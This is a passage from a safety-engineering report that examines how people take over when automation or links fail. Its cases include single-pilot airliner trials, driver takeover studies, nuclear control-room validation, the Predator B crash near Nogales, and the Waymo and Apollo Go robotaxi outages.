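The operators in the previous experiments were awake and at their controls when the link failed. Designers also need to know what happens when the link works but someone is asleep, ill or overwhelmed. The main recent evidence comes from a European study of long-haul airliners with one pilot in the cockpit during cruise while the other sleeps. EASA commissioned the study to assess whether this could be as safe as keeping two pilots at the controls. The final reports appeared in June 2025.

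### Two emergencies in an A350

*Nominal and Failure Condition Simulator Studies* (Niedermeier and Buch, 2025) describes trials held in September 2024 in an Airbus A350 simulator in Munich. Nine two-pilot crews each flew two scenarios. All 18 pilots were men, and 15 were flying for airlines. In every run the captain rested while the second pilot, usually a first officer, flew alone. The researchers fixed the roles this way so that a captain alone in the cockpit could not decide everything himself.

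The captains did not sleep. A researcher took each one to a briefing room or coffee bar and brought him back two or three minutes after the first officer pressed the call button. To represent sleep inertia, the grogginess that follows waking, the researchers did not let him operate anything or take part in decisions until 15 minutes after the call. Until then, he could study the displays and listen to a briefing.

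The medical scenario took place off Portugal, on a flight from Frankfurt to Buenos Aires. Ten minutes after the captain left, the cabin crew reported a dizzy passenger. After 20 minutes the passenger was unconscious, and after 30 he was awake and stable. After 35 minutes a doctor on board asked the crew to land as soon as possible. Meanwhile, the weather at Lisbon worsened until the airport closed, and only the first officer received the notice. The checklist did not specify when he should call the captain.

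In the other scenario, a flight to San Francisco, one hydraulic system overheated at the edge of the North Atlantic. The checklist clearly required the first officer to call the captain. As the captain sat down, the other hydraulic system began to lose fluid. The aircraft then depended on its electrical backup, needed a longer runway and displayed an instruction to land as soon as possible. The first officer had to work through both failures himself while the captain watched.

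### Calling the captain, and waiting for him

All nine first officers called the captain after the hydraulic failure. In the medical scenario, four called after the first or second message from the cabin, and the other five waited until the doctor's request. Under the 15-minute rule, the captains those five called could not help until at least 15 minutes after that request.

Pilots who called the captain early wanted time to build a shared understanding before the workload rose, while those who called late tended to put reaching the destination first. Some pilots said they would probably have waited longer on a real flight, where they would be reluctant to wake a captain unnecessarily. The delays measured in the simulator may therefore be too short. Pilots would be under more pressure to wait if airlines used the extra rest to schedule longer flights, because interrupting the captain's rest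 could then force the aircraft to divert.

Captains broke the 15-minute rule in 11 of the 18 runs, and only one crew obeyed it in both scenarios. Two captains resumed their duties within three minutes of the call. Pilots described the wait as artificial, which is understandable because the captains had come from a coffee bar and had not been asleep. A groggy captain might be more willing to wait. However, Zon and Roelen (2025) warn in *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* that people assess their own sleep inertia inaccurately, so he might also misjudge his condition.

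In eight of the 18 runs, the first officer chose an airport without waiting for the captain to return and recover. In four of these, the crew later chose a different airport. One first officer headed for Lisbon because he had overlooked that it was closed, and he noticed the mistake only while explaining his reasoning to the captain.

This looks like a strong argument for having a second pilot, although the captain of another crew, who had also missed the notice, initially chose Lisbon after returning. No crew flew either scenario with both pilots in the cockpit throughout, so the trials cannot show how many of the errors a normal crew would also have made.

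Three crews left reverse thrust out of their landing calculations, although the hydraulic failure had not affected it. By their figures, only London had a long enough runway, and it was about an hour's flight further away. Niedermeier and Buch again could not establish whether the crews had forgotten reverse thrust or wanted an extra margin.

Another error is easier to connect with working alone. Seconds after the first hydraulic failure, a first officer accidentally switched off the autopilot, which he later blamed on his workload. A second alarm alerted him to the mistake, which a colleague might also have caught.

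Waiting for the captain also took one aircraft further from the British airports, because its first officer continued towards Iceland so that the captain could join the decision.

### Why the awareness scores are misleading

The pilots rated their mental demand from 0 to 10 and their situation awareness on a scale of up to 70. The table gives their average ratings for the time before and after the captain officially returned to duty.

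| Scenario and period | First officer's mental demand | First officer's awareness | Captain's awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, before | 3.0 | 39.0 | 49.6 |
| Medical, after | 4.0 | 44.7 | 48.3 |
| Hydraulic, before | 7.9 | 32.8 | 46.9 |
| Hydraulic, after | 6.8 | 37.4 | 38.6 |

Individual ratings varied widely around the averages. While handling the hydraulic failures alone, two first officers rated their mental demand at 10 and two rated it at zero. Six of the nine captains started helping too early in that scenario, so the ratings probably understate the load on a pilot who gets no help.

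The captains reported better awareness than the first officers, even though they had missed the start of each emergency. Niedermeier and Buch take this as a sign that captains caught up quickly, though they also write that the scores are "not completely meaningful". The scoring formula could also explain the result, because it adds a pilot's understanding to his available attention and subtracts the demands of the situation. A captain who is only allowed to watch faces few demands, so he scores well even if he has missed something important. In the hydraulic scenario, the captains' average fell by eight points once they were back on duty.

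Stopping the simulator to ask which airports were open would have been more informative. In the debriefings, most captains said the A350's status pages made it easy to catch up on the aircraft's condition. Some missed the history, including what the first officer had already done. Several pilots said the same failures would have been much harder to handle in an older Airbus, so the workload results may not apply to other aircraft.

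### Woken for an engine fire

*Ancillary Report on Task 4 “Duration of sleep inertia” and Task 6* (Fischer, Buch and Niedermeier, 2025) describes a separate experiment in an A320 simulator. Five crews arrived at 3 a.m. after about three and a half hours' sleep. This time the captain flew, and the first officer actually slept in the cockpit seat, with electrodes on his face.

In three crews, news that the destination had closed interrupted the first officer's rest after 67 minutes, and an engine caught fire three minutes later. The two first officers in these crews with usable sleep recordings had slept for an average of 38 minutes and had been awake for about four minutes when the fire started. In the other two crews, the rest ended as planned, and the first officer had been awake for about an hour by the time of the fire.

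| Action, measured from the start of the fire | Rest interrupted | Rest completed |
|---|---|---|
| Press the engine fire button | 1.0 minute | 0.9 minutes |
| Release the first extinguisher | 1.2 minutes | 1.0 minute |
| Release the second extinguisher | 2.0 minutes | 1.8 minutes |
| Clear the fire warning | 6.1 minutes | 2.3 minutes |

The urgent actions took almost the same time in both groups. Much of the difference in clearing the warning, which is not an urgent action, came from one crew. Fischer and colleagues conclude that sleep inertia did not slow the crews in this scenario, but note that it generally affects accuracy more than speed. Both sleepers with recordings had woken from light sleep, which probably made the test easier.

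The crew's speed can also hide one member's failure. One of the three woken first officers judged himself unfit to act, so the captain did both jobs and had to check his own actions. He succeeded, but shutting down the wrong engine could be disastrous, and a fast time does not show that anyone else could have stopped the captain from doing so.

The captains who stayed awake were not in good condition either. Four of the five reported high fatigue, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. They could not have coffee or food, and no comparison crew flew with both pilots on duty throughout, so the experiment does not show how much of the fatigue came from being alone. The results still suggest that relying on the pilot who is awake as a backup for the sleeping one is risky, because a common cause, such as a 3 a.m. start, can impair both.

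The researchers wanted ten crews to fly both versions, but in ten months they recruited only five, partly because the subject is politically sensitive among pilots and the study paid only expenses. Five crews were too few for the planned statistical tests.

It is also unclear how long a woken pilot should wait before making decisions. European guidance on short cockpit naps recommends 20 minutes of recovery after a rest of up to 45 minutes, but Zon and Roelen cite evidence that sleep inertia can last for 35 minutes. A 35-minute wait would protect the flight from a groggy pilot's decisions but leave the other pilot to handle an emergency alone during that time.

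### Noticing that a pilot has failed

In both trials the lone pilot could call for help. If the pilot collapses, something else has to detect this, wake the pilot's colleague and keep the aircraft safe in the meantime. *Report on pilot incapacitation management* (Roelen, Simons and colleagues, 2024) reviewed how this might work.

Zon and Roelen compare possible automatic monitors with a human colleague. In a 1971 experiment, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice a simulated subtle incapacitation, 90 seconds on average. Zon and Roelen propose similar performance as the standard for an automatic monitor. That may be fast enough for an airliner cruising on autopilot, but a remotely driven car at 10 km/h covers 250 metres in 90 seconds. At roadworks, the car would have to protect people long before anyone noticed that its driver was impaired.

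Roelen and colleagues found no single instrument that detects every kind of incapacitation. Sunglasses and changing light can interfere with eye trackers, and movement can disturb heart-rate sensors. A sensitive monitor raises many false alarms, but a less sensitive one may take several minutes to detect sleep. Monitoring the controls does not solve the problem, because a healthy pilot may have little to do for long periods in cruise. A dead-man's switch requires regular action, but an unconscious person can hold down a pedal, as happened in the 2003 Waterfall rail accident in Australia.

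Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes. They would probably notice if the pilot had collapsed, but perhaps not if the pilot was confused, and either problem might go unnoticed until the next check. Cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

Roelen and colleagues would classify a failure to detect incapacitation as "major", with a limit of about one in 100,000 flight hours. How strict this limit is depends on what counts as incapacitation. They cite a rate of up to 0.45 medical incapacitations per million flight hours and give a figure ten times lower in their conclusion. If the limit applies to undetected cases, either rate would meet it even without a monitor.

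In their survey of 6,300 pilots, however, respondents reported noticing a subtle incapacitation in a colleague once every 435 flight hours on average. To bring that rate down to the limit, a monitor would have to catch all but about one case in 230. The figure is rough because the survey relied on pilots' memory and did not define subtle incapacitation. Fatigue was the problem pilots mentioned most, and a monitor designed only to detect heart attacks and strokes would miss it.

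The classification also needs testing. It seems reasonable if the aircraft can fly safely by itself until the sleeping pilot recovers. But if the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, that pilot may have only 15 seconds to wake up and put on an oxygen mask. As with the 737 MAX, the severity assigned to the failure depends on an assumption about how people will respond.

A second pilot has a good record as a fallback. *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) cites US data from the 1980s. In scheduled airline flying, the other pilot landed safely after all 51 recorded pilot incapacitations. In charter and other on-demand flying, 32 incapacitations led to 32 deaths, all on flights with one pilot. The comparison is imperfect because the aircraft and operations differed, and accident records may omit lone pilots who recovered.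 Even so, any replacement for the second pilot has to match the airline record.

### Unsafe, or not shown to be safe

Zon and Roelen conclude that equivalent safety "can currently not be demonstrated". Their main concerns are detecting incapacitation, replacing the checks that pilots make on each other, and sleep inertia. They also found no good solution for toilet breaks. Healthy pilots need one after a little more than two hours on average, but the study assumed that a pilot would be alone for up to two and a half hours. A pilot who cannot wait may have to leave the controls to a colleague who is not yet fully awake.

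EASA states the result more cautiously, saying that "within the limits of the research", safety equivalent to that of today's cockpit cannot be sufficiently demonstrated. The agency now plans to focus on new cockpit technology for flights that still have two pilots. It would consider smaller crews only if data from those flights showed a safety benefit.

Pilots' associations, including the European Cockpit Association, oppose reduced crews and see the result as confirmation that two pilots should stay at the controls. Manufacturers argue that new systems, procedures and training would make up for the missing pilot. They told the researchers that the aircraft would monitor the pilot's condition, but did not disclose how the system would work or what it could detect. Zon and Roelen repeatedly write that this left them unable to estimate how effective the manufacturers' systems would be.

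The study used an A350, which was built for two pilots, so it cannot show how well a cockpit designed for one would perform. But a manufacturer cannot get credit for a system that nobody outside the company has been able to assess. If manufacturers think the study tested the wrong aircraft, they can provide a suitable one for outside assessment.

The European study did not establish that flying with one pilot is more dangerous, or that any added danger is below an agreed limit. It had no two-pilot comparison and too few crews to measure a difference in risk. This lack of evidence justifies withholding approval, because the applicant has to demonstrate safety, but it doesn't show that every possible design would be unsafe.

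Small trials can still rule out a particular procedure. Eight of the nine crews broke the 15-minute rule at least once. If only half of all crews would break it, a result at least this bad would occur about 2% of the time. A designer should not base a safety argument on captains sitting still for 15 minutes during an emergency, although the artificial setting is open to question.

### Drivers taking over from automation

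Researchers study the same problem in automated cars, where people have less time to respond. In a typical simulator experiment, the automation drives while the participant reads or watches a video. An alarm then sounds because the car cannot handle something ahead. The researchers measure how long the participant takes to steer or brake and how well they avoid the hazard.

The review of 129 studies on which Hickert and colleagues based their five-second limit found that mean takeover times averaged a little under three seconds. People responded faster when the situation was urgent, when their hands were empty and when they had already experienced a takeover in the experiment. Times also tended to vary more in conditions where the average was longer, so slow drivers matter most in those conditions.

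Eriksson and Stanton (2017) asked 26 drivers in a simulator to take over from the automation when there was no emergency, and their times ranged from about 2 to 26 seconds. These drivers may have been taking care, so their times should not be treated as emergency reaction times. However, they show that drivers who can choose when to take over may want far more than the usual few seconds.

Drivers who take over quickly from automation can still drive badly. Gold and colleagues (2013) found that drivers warned five seconds before a hazard reacted faster than those warned seven seconds before it, but generally drove worse. A company that reported only reaction times could make the shorter warning look better.

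All these times are measured from an alarm, but in a silent failure the driver first has to realise that the automation is not going to act. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. After about half an hour, the car failed to respond to an object in its path. Twenty-one drivers hit the object while looking at it, even though the researchers had explained the system's limits. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but many still expected the car to avoid the object.

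In the A350 trials, the aircraft detected both hydraulic failures and displayed the right checklist. Pilots suggested in the debriefings that vaguer failures, such as unreliable airspeed, would be harder to diagnose. The trials therefore provide little evidence of how a lone pilot would cope with a system that was wrong but gave no warning.

### Validating a nuclear control room

The nuclear industry has a more formal method for testing people and machines together, called integrated system validation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sets it out in NUREG-0711, its guidance for reviewing the human-factors work behind a plant. Near the end of the design process, complete crews work through realistic scenarios in a simulator with the control room's actual displays, alarms and procedures.

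The scenarios have to include failures of the crew's own equipment as well as of the plant. For example, a pipe might leak while one sensor gives a false water level and some screens are blank. The crew must work out which information to trust, switch to backup displays and still cool the reactor in time. The guidance also calls for conditions known to make work harder, such as high workload and fatigue.

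The applicant decides in advance which measurements determine whether the design passes, such as whether the crew starts a pump in time. Other measurements, such as workload ratings, help explain a poor result. If a crew misses a pass criterion, the applicant has to find the cause and resolve it before treating the design as validated. The crews should resemble the plant's real operators and exclude anyone who helped with the design.

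Under this method, the A350 trials would have needed criteria such as "the crew never heads for a closed airport" or "someone checks every irreversible action". A run in which the first officer chose Lisbon would have failed, even though the crew corrected the mistake later. NUREG-0711 makes a bad result harder to explain away, but a validation still uses only a limited set of crews and scenarios, so the problem of small numbers remains.

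### What carries over to other systems

The three kinds of experiment are too different for designers to transfer their numbers directly.

| | Airliner with one pilot resting | Automated car | Nuclear control room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to respond | A trained colleague, perhaps asleep | An ordinary driver, often distracted | A trained crew already on duty |
| Time scale | Minutes | Seconds | Usually minutes or longer |
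| What happens meanwhile | The autopilot keeps flying, if it still works | The car may soon reach the hazard | Automatic protection may already have acted |
| Main measures | Decisions, ratings and time to complete actions | Speed and quality of the takeover | Criteria set in advance for the plant and crew |

These experiments indicate that people need enough warning to do more than make the first movement. The woken first officers were in the cockpit when the engine caught fire, but one was not fit to help. Drivers with five seconds' warning reached the controls but drove worse. A designer should therefore measure the time until the person can make a sound decision, and allow for slow people as well as average ones.

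The experiments also show that people can be present without understanding the situation. The drivers who crashed in Victor and colleagues' study were looking at the object they hit. In the A350, one first officer discovered his mistake because he had to explain the situation aloud, which supports making a structured briefing part of the handover. But a briefing helps only if someone has correct information. If everyone in a control room relies on the same false sensor, they may agree on the wrong answer, so nuclear crews also have to practise with degraded instruments.

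All three depend for recovery on something that keeps the system safe while people work out what is happening. An airliner on autopilot can often give them several minutes. A car among traffic cones can give them time only by stopping somewhere safe. A remote operator who replaces a collapsed colleague may need that time as much as a returning captain does.

The company could test this by having one operator stop responding halfway through the roadworks, without any alarm, while still holding the controls. It should time how long it takes from that moment until a second operator can correctly say where the workers are, which way is clear and what the car is doing. If the car moves on before then, or cannot wait safely, the design fails.

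## Field trials and incidents in service

In a simulator, researchers choose the failure and when it happens. Field trials also produce unplanned failures, because real machines fall over, lose power and meet obstacles that nobody modelled. In service, all failures are unplanned, so an incident can combine them in a way that the analysts, the experimenters and the certification authority all missed, but by then it can hurt members of the public.

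### Disaster robots on a bad link

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a competition for disaster robots in which it deliberately disrupted the link between each robot and its operators. According to Robohub's *DARPA's Robotics Challenge*, it did this because heavy radiation shielding and power cuts had disrupted communication with robots inside the plant during the Fukushima nuclear disaster. DARPA wanted people without special expertise to be able to supervise robots despite low bandwidth, high latency and an intermittent connection.

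In the first trials, in December 2013, DARPA at times limited the link to 100 kilobits per second, with a latency of 500 milliseconds. At that rate, a one-megabyte image would take 80 seconds to arrive. The programme's manager, Gill Pratt, told Communications of the ACM that teams had coped better than DARPA expected. Robots in the top half of the field made substantial progress even when the link was at its worst.

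DARPA held the finals of its Robotics Challenge in Pomona, California, in June 2015. IWL supplied the network emulators, and according to its *Degrading the Network at the DARPA Robotics Finals*, video and 3D images reached the operators only intermittently. The emulators also limited bandwidth and dropped packets, and Robohub reported before the event that DARPA planned outages of up to a minute. An operator who sees only occasional pictures can't steer every movement. DARPA hoped teams would respond by having the robot identify and perform the task with less input from the operator.

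Only three of the 23 teams in the 2015 DARPA Robotics Challenge completed all eight tasks, which included getting out of a vehicle, turning a valve, cutting a hole in a wall and climbing stairs. *Why So Many Robots Struggled with the DARPA Challenge* (Crowe, 2015) gives the degraded communications link as a reason. The link probably contributed, but walking over rubble was hard for a robot in 2015 even with a good connection. DARPA did not run the same course with a good link, so the results can't separate the two effects.

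Several teams at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals also blamed their own operators' mistakes for falls and lost time. *Analysis of human–robot interaction at the DARPA Robotics Challenge Finals* (2017) covers 20 of the teams, observed at work in their control rooms. Boston Engineering (2022), summarising the evaluation team's findings, advises teams with many operators to use fewer or to divide the work by function, so that whoever is in control keeps good situation awareness. Success depended heavily on technique and training, on trying a movement in simulation before the robot made it, and on combining data from several sensors. A company that plans to cope with bad links by adding operators should therefore test whether they help.

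In a later DARPA competition, the Subterranean Challenge, rock and sharp corners blocked the radio signals, so no emulator was needed. The final took place in September 2021 in a former limestone mine in Kentucky, and only one person in each team could command the robots during a run. The robots dropped radio relays behind them, kept exploring beyond the range of the last relay, and came back to report what they found. The winning team, CERBERUS, located 23 of 40 hidden objects in an hour.

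These robots normally lost their link during operation, and carrying on was a reasonable fallback because a wrong turn in an empty mine hurts nobody. A car among roadworkers can't use the same fallback. The completion rates are also out of date, since robots have improved greatly. DARPA's method is still useful because it publicly tested competing designs on the same tasks with the same kinds of link failure, whereas the 2025 test of remote driving over 5G measured the delay of a working link. An authority could improve on DARPA's method by also having each design complete the course with a good link.

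### A frozen console near Nogales

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B drone with a 66-foot wingspan, which US Customs and Border Protection used for surveillance, crashed within 100 yards of a house near Nogales, Arizona. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) and its *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the agency, reconstruct how the crew lost an aircraft that was working properly when the trouble began.

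The crew controlled the drone from a ground station with two nearly identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, while a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second. Each console had a lever whose function depended on who was using it. For the pilot, the forward position supplied fuel to the engine and the middle position cut it off. For the camera operator, the middle position locked the camera's iris, and the lever usually stayed there. If the pilot's console failed, he could transfer control to the second one, but the engine would stop unless he first moved that console's lever forward.

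A checklist required the pilot to match the levers and have a pilot in each seat before switching. But when his screen froze shortly after 3 a.m., he was in a hurry and didn't use the checklist. The agent had left the second console, and the technician who should have acted as copilot did not.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 3:32:57 | The pilot transfers control to the second console |
| 3:32:58 | The data show its lever in the position that cuts off the fuel |
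| 3:33:01 | The console displays an engine-out warning |
| 3:33:15 | The camera picture disappears |
| 3:35:03 | The ground station loses all data from the drone |

The pilot noticed the drone was losing height but did not know why. The upper display, where he would normally have seen engine data, showed none. The lower display mixed the engine warning with several others, and the console used the same tone for every fault. The technician heard the tone but thought it meant they had lost the satellite link. They concluded that the second console had frozen too, and shut down the ground transmitter so that the drone would start its lost-link procedure.

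The procedure started as designed. The crew expected the drone to climb to 15,000 feet and follow a stored route until they regained contact, but it had no engine power. It glided below the line of sight of the ground antenna, and the crew never regained contact. The NTSB found that the second console had been working all along. If the pilot had recognised the engine failure, he should have been able to restart the engine.

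Closing one fuel valve also disabled the backups. Without the engine, the drone ran on its battery and switched off equipment to save power, including the satellite link and the transponder that sent its position and height to air traffic controllers. The automatic ignition system needed the satellite equipment, so it was unavailable too. In the hazard analysis's terms, this was a common-cause failure triggered by a camera lever in an everyday position.

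Air traffic controllers closed the airspace from 15,000 feet to the ground. The pilot did not tell them that the drone was descending, and nobody declared an emergency. The controllers expected the drone to take the route it had flown after several earlier link losses, when the engine was presumably running. Those losses were evidence that the fallback worked for a drone with power. A certification test that only cut the link would also have left the fallback untested without power.

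Model checking or a ground test could have exposed the problem before the drone entered service. Each lever has three positions and either console can be in control, so there are only 18 combinations. A model checker looking for unintended loss of fuel to the engine would have found that switching consoles with the second lever in the middle causes it in one step. Engineers could have found the same thing on the ground by switching consoles with the engine running and ignoring the checklist. To learn whether a pilot would notice the stopped engine, they would have needed a simulator, and none existed for the Predator B before the accident.

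There had also been warnings in service. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar drone operated by the US Coast Guard stopped after the crew switched positions, but they restarted it. The log for the Nogales drone listed 16 console freezes in less than five months but gave no supporting data on the causes. Before the drone's last flight, a technician dealt with the fault by swapping circuit cards between the consoles. None of the earlier cases had led to a crash, but there were too few to show that switching consoles was safe.

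Customs and Border Protection could not certify that the drone was airworthy, and the FAA temporarily waived the requirement because of national security and past experience with similar aircraft. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator A, which has no lever that pilots must match between consoles, but only 27 on the Predator B. He had not completed the training on handing over control in flight. An official verbally approved him to fly only if an instructor was in the ground station, but the instructor was in a building across the ramp.

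The FAA's authorisation required an automatic lost-link procedure to make the drone's behaviour predictable, but nobody had shown that the procedure was safe. The pilot who set up the flight had programmed an initial lost-link altitude of 9,000 feet, well below the approved airspace, and the NTSB found that pilots did not know the path the drone would initially follow. A contractor had chosen the waypoints using a satellite-image website, where some images were one to three years old, and nobody used another method to confirm that the waypoints avoided populated areas. If contact never returned, the drone would circle until it ran out of fuel and crashed somewhere along the route.

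The NTSB found that the probable cause was the pilot's failure to use the checklist and the instructor's absence. It listed the unresolved console failures, poor maintenance procedures and weak oversight as contributing factors. The probable cause alone might lead to retraining pilots without redesigning the lever. In its recommendation letter, the NTSB asked for design changes, including protection against accidental engine shutdowns, clearer warnings and a way to restart the engine without the main link. One proposed change would block a transfer while the levers are in different positions. This is better than another reminder to use the checklist because it also protects a pilot who skips the checklist in a hurry.

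### Dark traffic signals in San Francisco

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco. Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but so many cars sent confirmation requests that the remote staff could not keep up. The service would have failed this way even if the cars and their communications had worked as designed.

SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, describes the effects in its summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve the car, and first responders moved at least two themselves. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

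Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline for first responders. City officials complained that one response took almost an hour. The hotline is supposed to help firefighters get a stalled car out of their way quickly, but the event that stalled the cars had also overloaded the hotline.

The 7,000 crossings and the 1,500 stalled cars can't be combined into a failure rate, because one figure counts signals and the other counts cars. To calculate a rate, we would need to know how often cars approached a dark signal, how often they requested help and how long they waited. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say how long disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote operators it had for its fleet. The ratio of one to 43 it published for February 2026 doesn't show how many operators were on duty during the blackout.

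Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith considered several in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*: the mobile network might have failed, the cars might have rejected the operators' guidance, or the company might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. Waymo's account supports overload as the cause, but poor sorting and assignment could still explain why the delays became so long. Photographs showed robotaxis blocking other robotaxis, so an operator might help the first car in the request queue and find it still can't move. The earlier queueing calculation doesn't account for this because it treats each request as separate. A better model would include the cars' positions and could be used to test whether operators should first help the car that frees the most others.

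Smith also argues that a car may not qualify as Level 4 if it waits in a live lane where a human driver would not stop. For years he has pressed for a minimum standard for the minimal risk condition in SAE J3016. The blackout is a good argument for such a standard, because without one a company could count each stalled car as having reached its fallback successfully.

Waymo eventually paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Waymo says it introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment and that they had worked in smaller outages. It has since begun giving its cars more information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. At the hearing, it also described more training for hotline staff and a system for prioritizing problems.

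Asking less often would reduce the queue but also remove a check. Suppose that operators correct the car's plan once in every 1,000 requests. If the cars had asked at all 7,000 signals, operators would have prevented about seven mistakes that the cars would otherwise have made. Accepting those mistakes might be worthwhile to keep ambulances moving, but Waymo needs to know the correction rate to decide. It could get the rate from its records of ordinary requests, although operators under pressure might approve plans more readily.

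Waymo announced an outside audit of its remote assistance in November 2025, the month before the blackout. Such an audit can check training, procedures and staffing and still miss an overload if the auditors look only at a normal day. To find the overload, they would have had to estimate how many requests would arrive if a third of the city lost power, and compare that with the number the staff could answer. The blackout shows why an assessor should read an audit's scope before relying on its conclusion, though it does not show that this audit was wrong about what it examined.

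The event was foreseeable. Smith and a colleague, Matt Wansley, had already called for emergency planning that covered lost communications, overwhelmed remote assistants and too few crews to retrieve cars. In late 2024, an advisory committee to the US Department of Transportation also recommended planning for emergencies. Testing one car at one dark signal would not have exposed the problem, but Waymo could have estimated the whole fleet's requests from the number per car in a smaller outage. It could also have run a drill in the real control centre, with operators answering requests from hundreds of simulated cars while other people called the hotline. The drill would have tested the people, the queueing software and the hotline together without blocking a street.

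### Stopped robotaxis in Wuhan

At 8:57 p.m. on 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began to receive reports that driverless taxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) quotes a traffic officer who said at least 100 vehicles were affected. Police reported no injuries.

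*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes videos of other vehicles rear-ending stopped taxis. Brettin and colleagues had warned of such collisions when they simulated cars that brake after losing their communication link. In Wuhan, though, some of the taxis may have been stationary for a while before another vehicle hit them, a different hazard that would need a different remedy.

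One passenger told Wang that his taxi had stopped on an elevated ring road and that customer service did not answer his repeated calls. After about half an hour, an automated voice in the car said the cause was a "network issue". He could open the door but stayed inside because of the fast traffic, and his 20-minute trip took nearly two hours. Another passenger waited ten minutes for staff, though the car's screen had said five. He then pressed the SOS button and reached a person in less than 20 seconds, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

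The official account of the cause contains very little detail. Police preliminarily attributed the incident to a system failure, and on 2 April the city's transport bureau promised to publish the results of its investigation. FintecDaily reported in early September that Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or what it had changed, although its taxis had returned to some outer districts in August. Other sources have offered more specific explanations, including *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a commentary from 凤凰网科技.

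| Explanation | Who gave it | How much weight it can bear |
|---|---|---|
| A system failure | Wuhan police | Official, but preliminary and too vague to act on |
| A network problem | An automated message and a customer service agent | From the company, but without any details |
| Broken communication between the cars and the company's central systems | Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, quoted by Wang | An expert's inference from so many cars stopping at once |
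| The same break, which triggered a programmed stop | 凤凰网科技 | Stated as fact, but without a named source |

A break in communication fits the evidence best. Wang's passenger said that his taxi pulled off the main carriageway after the SOS system responded, so the car could apparently still drive and may have been waiting for an instruction or permission from the control centre. If so, the fallback depended on the communication link, which is the weakness that Brettin and colleagues wanted to rule out. But this is one passenger's account of one car, and a fault in Baidu's central software could have looked the same to him.

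Different causes call for different tests, and until someone publishes the cause, other companies can't tell which tests they need. If the link failed, Baidu could have found the problem by disconnecting a group of cars on a closed road and requiring each to leave the traffic lanes without help. Disconnecting one car might not have seemed alarming, since a crew can collect a single stopped taxi in perhaps half an hour. At that rate, ten crews would need five hours to collect 100 taxis. If a faulty software update stopped the cars, disconnecting them would not have revealed the problem, and a better precaution would have been to update a few cars first.

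Apollo Go had already had smaller incidents in Wuhan. In July 2024, several of its cars stopped in the street and caused traffic jams, and in August the company suspended the service because of a map fault.

### How Chinese regulators responded

On 14 April 2026, three Chinese ministries ordered a nationwide campaign of self-inspection and correction in road testing, as Xinhua's *China urges orderly road testing of intelligent connected vehicles* (2026) reports. Two weeks later, a Bloomberg report in The Star, *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), cited unnamed people as saying that China had stopped issuing new licences for Level 4 vehicles, so companies could not enlarge their fleets, start new tests or move into new cities. The ministries did not comment, and Reuters' *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*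 says Reuters could not immediately verify the suspension.

Any freeze on new permits was temporary. *Robotaxis en Chine* (Tessier, 2026) reports that Momenta received a licence in July for tests in Shenzhen. *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that the carmaker Xpeng announced in October that it could carry paying passengers in driverless taxis in Guangzhou. Both permits came while the public still had no full explanation of the Wuhan outage. Regulators may know more than they have published, but outsiders can't judge whether the new services have the same weakness.

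China has also adopted its first mandatory safety standard for vehicles with Level 3 or Level 4 automation, which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Companies will have to carry out simulations, closed-course tests and road trials before deployment, according to *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles* (2026). TechNode reports that the standard, GB 44721-2026, also covers remote assistance. The commentary in 凤凰网科技 describes a June version that requires a car to control itself sensibly when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails, and forbids it to leave the problem to remote staff.

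That requirement addresses the failure that people suspect in Wuhan. The outage may have strengthened the case for it, but can't have prompted the standard as a whole, because the ministry had already published a draft for comment in February. The standard also requires a system to be at least as safe as a qualified, attentive human driver, as The Standard's *China issues mandatory safety requirements for autonomous vehicles* reports. An attentive driver doesn't stop on a ring road when the mobile network fails, so a car that did would seem not to meet this requirement. An examiner who tests one car at a time could still miss the effect of 100 cars stopping together.

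FintecDaily reports that since 18 August Baidu's passenger terms have listed network faults, lost communication and power failures among the known risks, which users accept by ordering a ride. This may affect who pays for an accident, but it doesn't make a stopped taxi safer, and drivers behind the taxi haven't accepted those terms.

### Counting the failures that end well

An incident becomes public when something visible goes wrong, such as a crash or a traffic jam. A car that loses its link for 20 seconds and pulls over safely doesn't make the news. The incidents in Nogales, San Francisco and Wuhan therefore show that certain failures can happen and give analysts specific cases to add to their tests, but they can't show how often such failures occur.

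A company could supply the missing figures by recording every lost link and how it ended. Suppose it reported 10,000 lost links and three collisions. If the losses were independent, the true rate would probably be below about eight collisions per 10,000. But if they came from 100 outages that each affected 100 cars, they would be much weaker evidence about the risk from outages. Even if none of the 100 outages had caused serious harm, the risk of serious harm in the next one could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. An authority should therefore ask for the number of separate causes as well as the number of cars affected.

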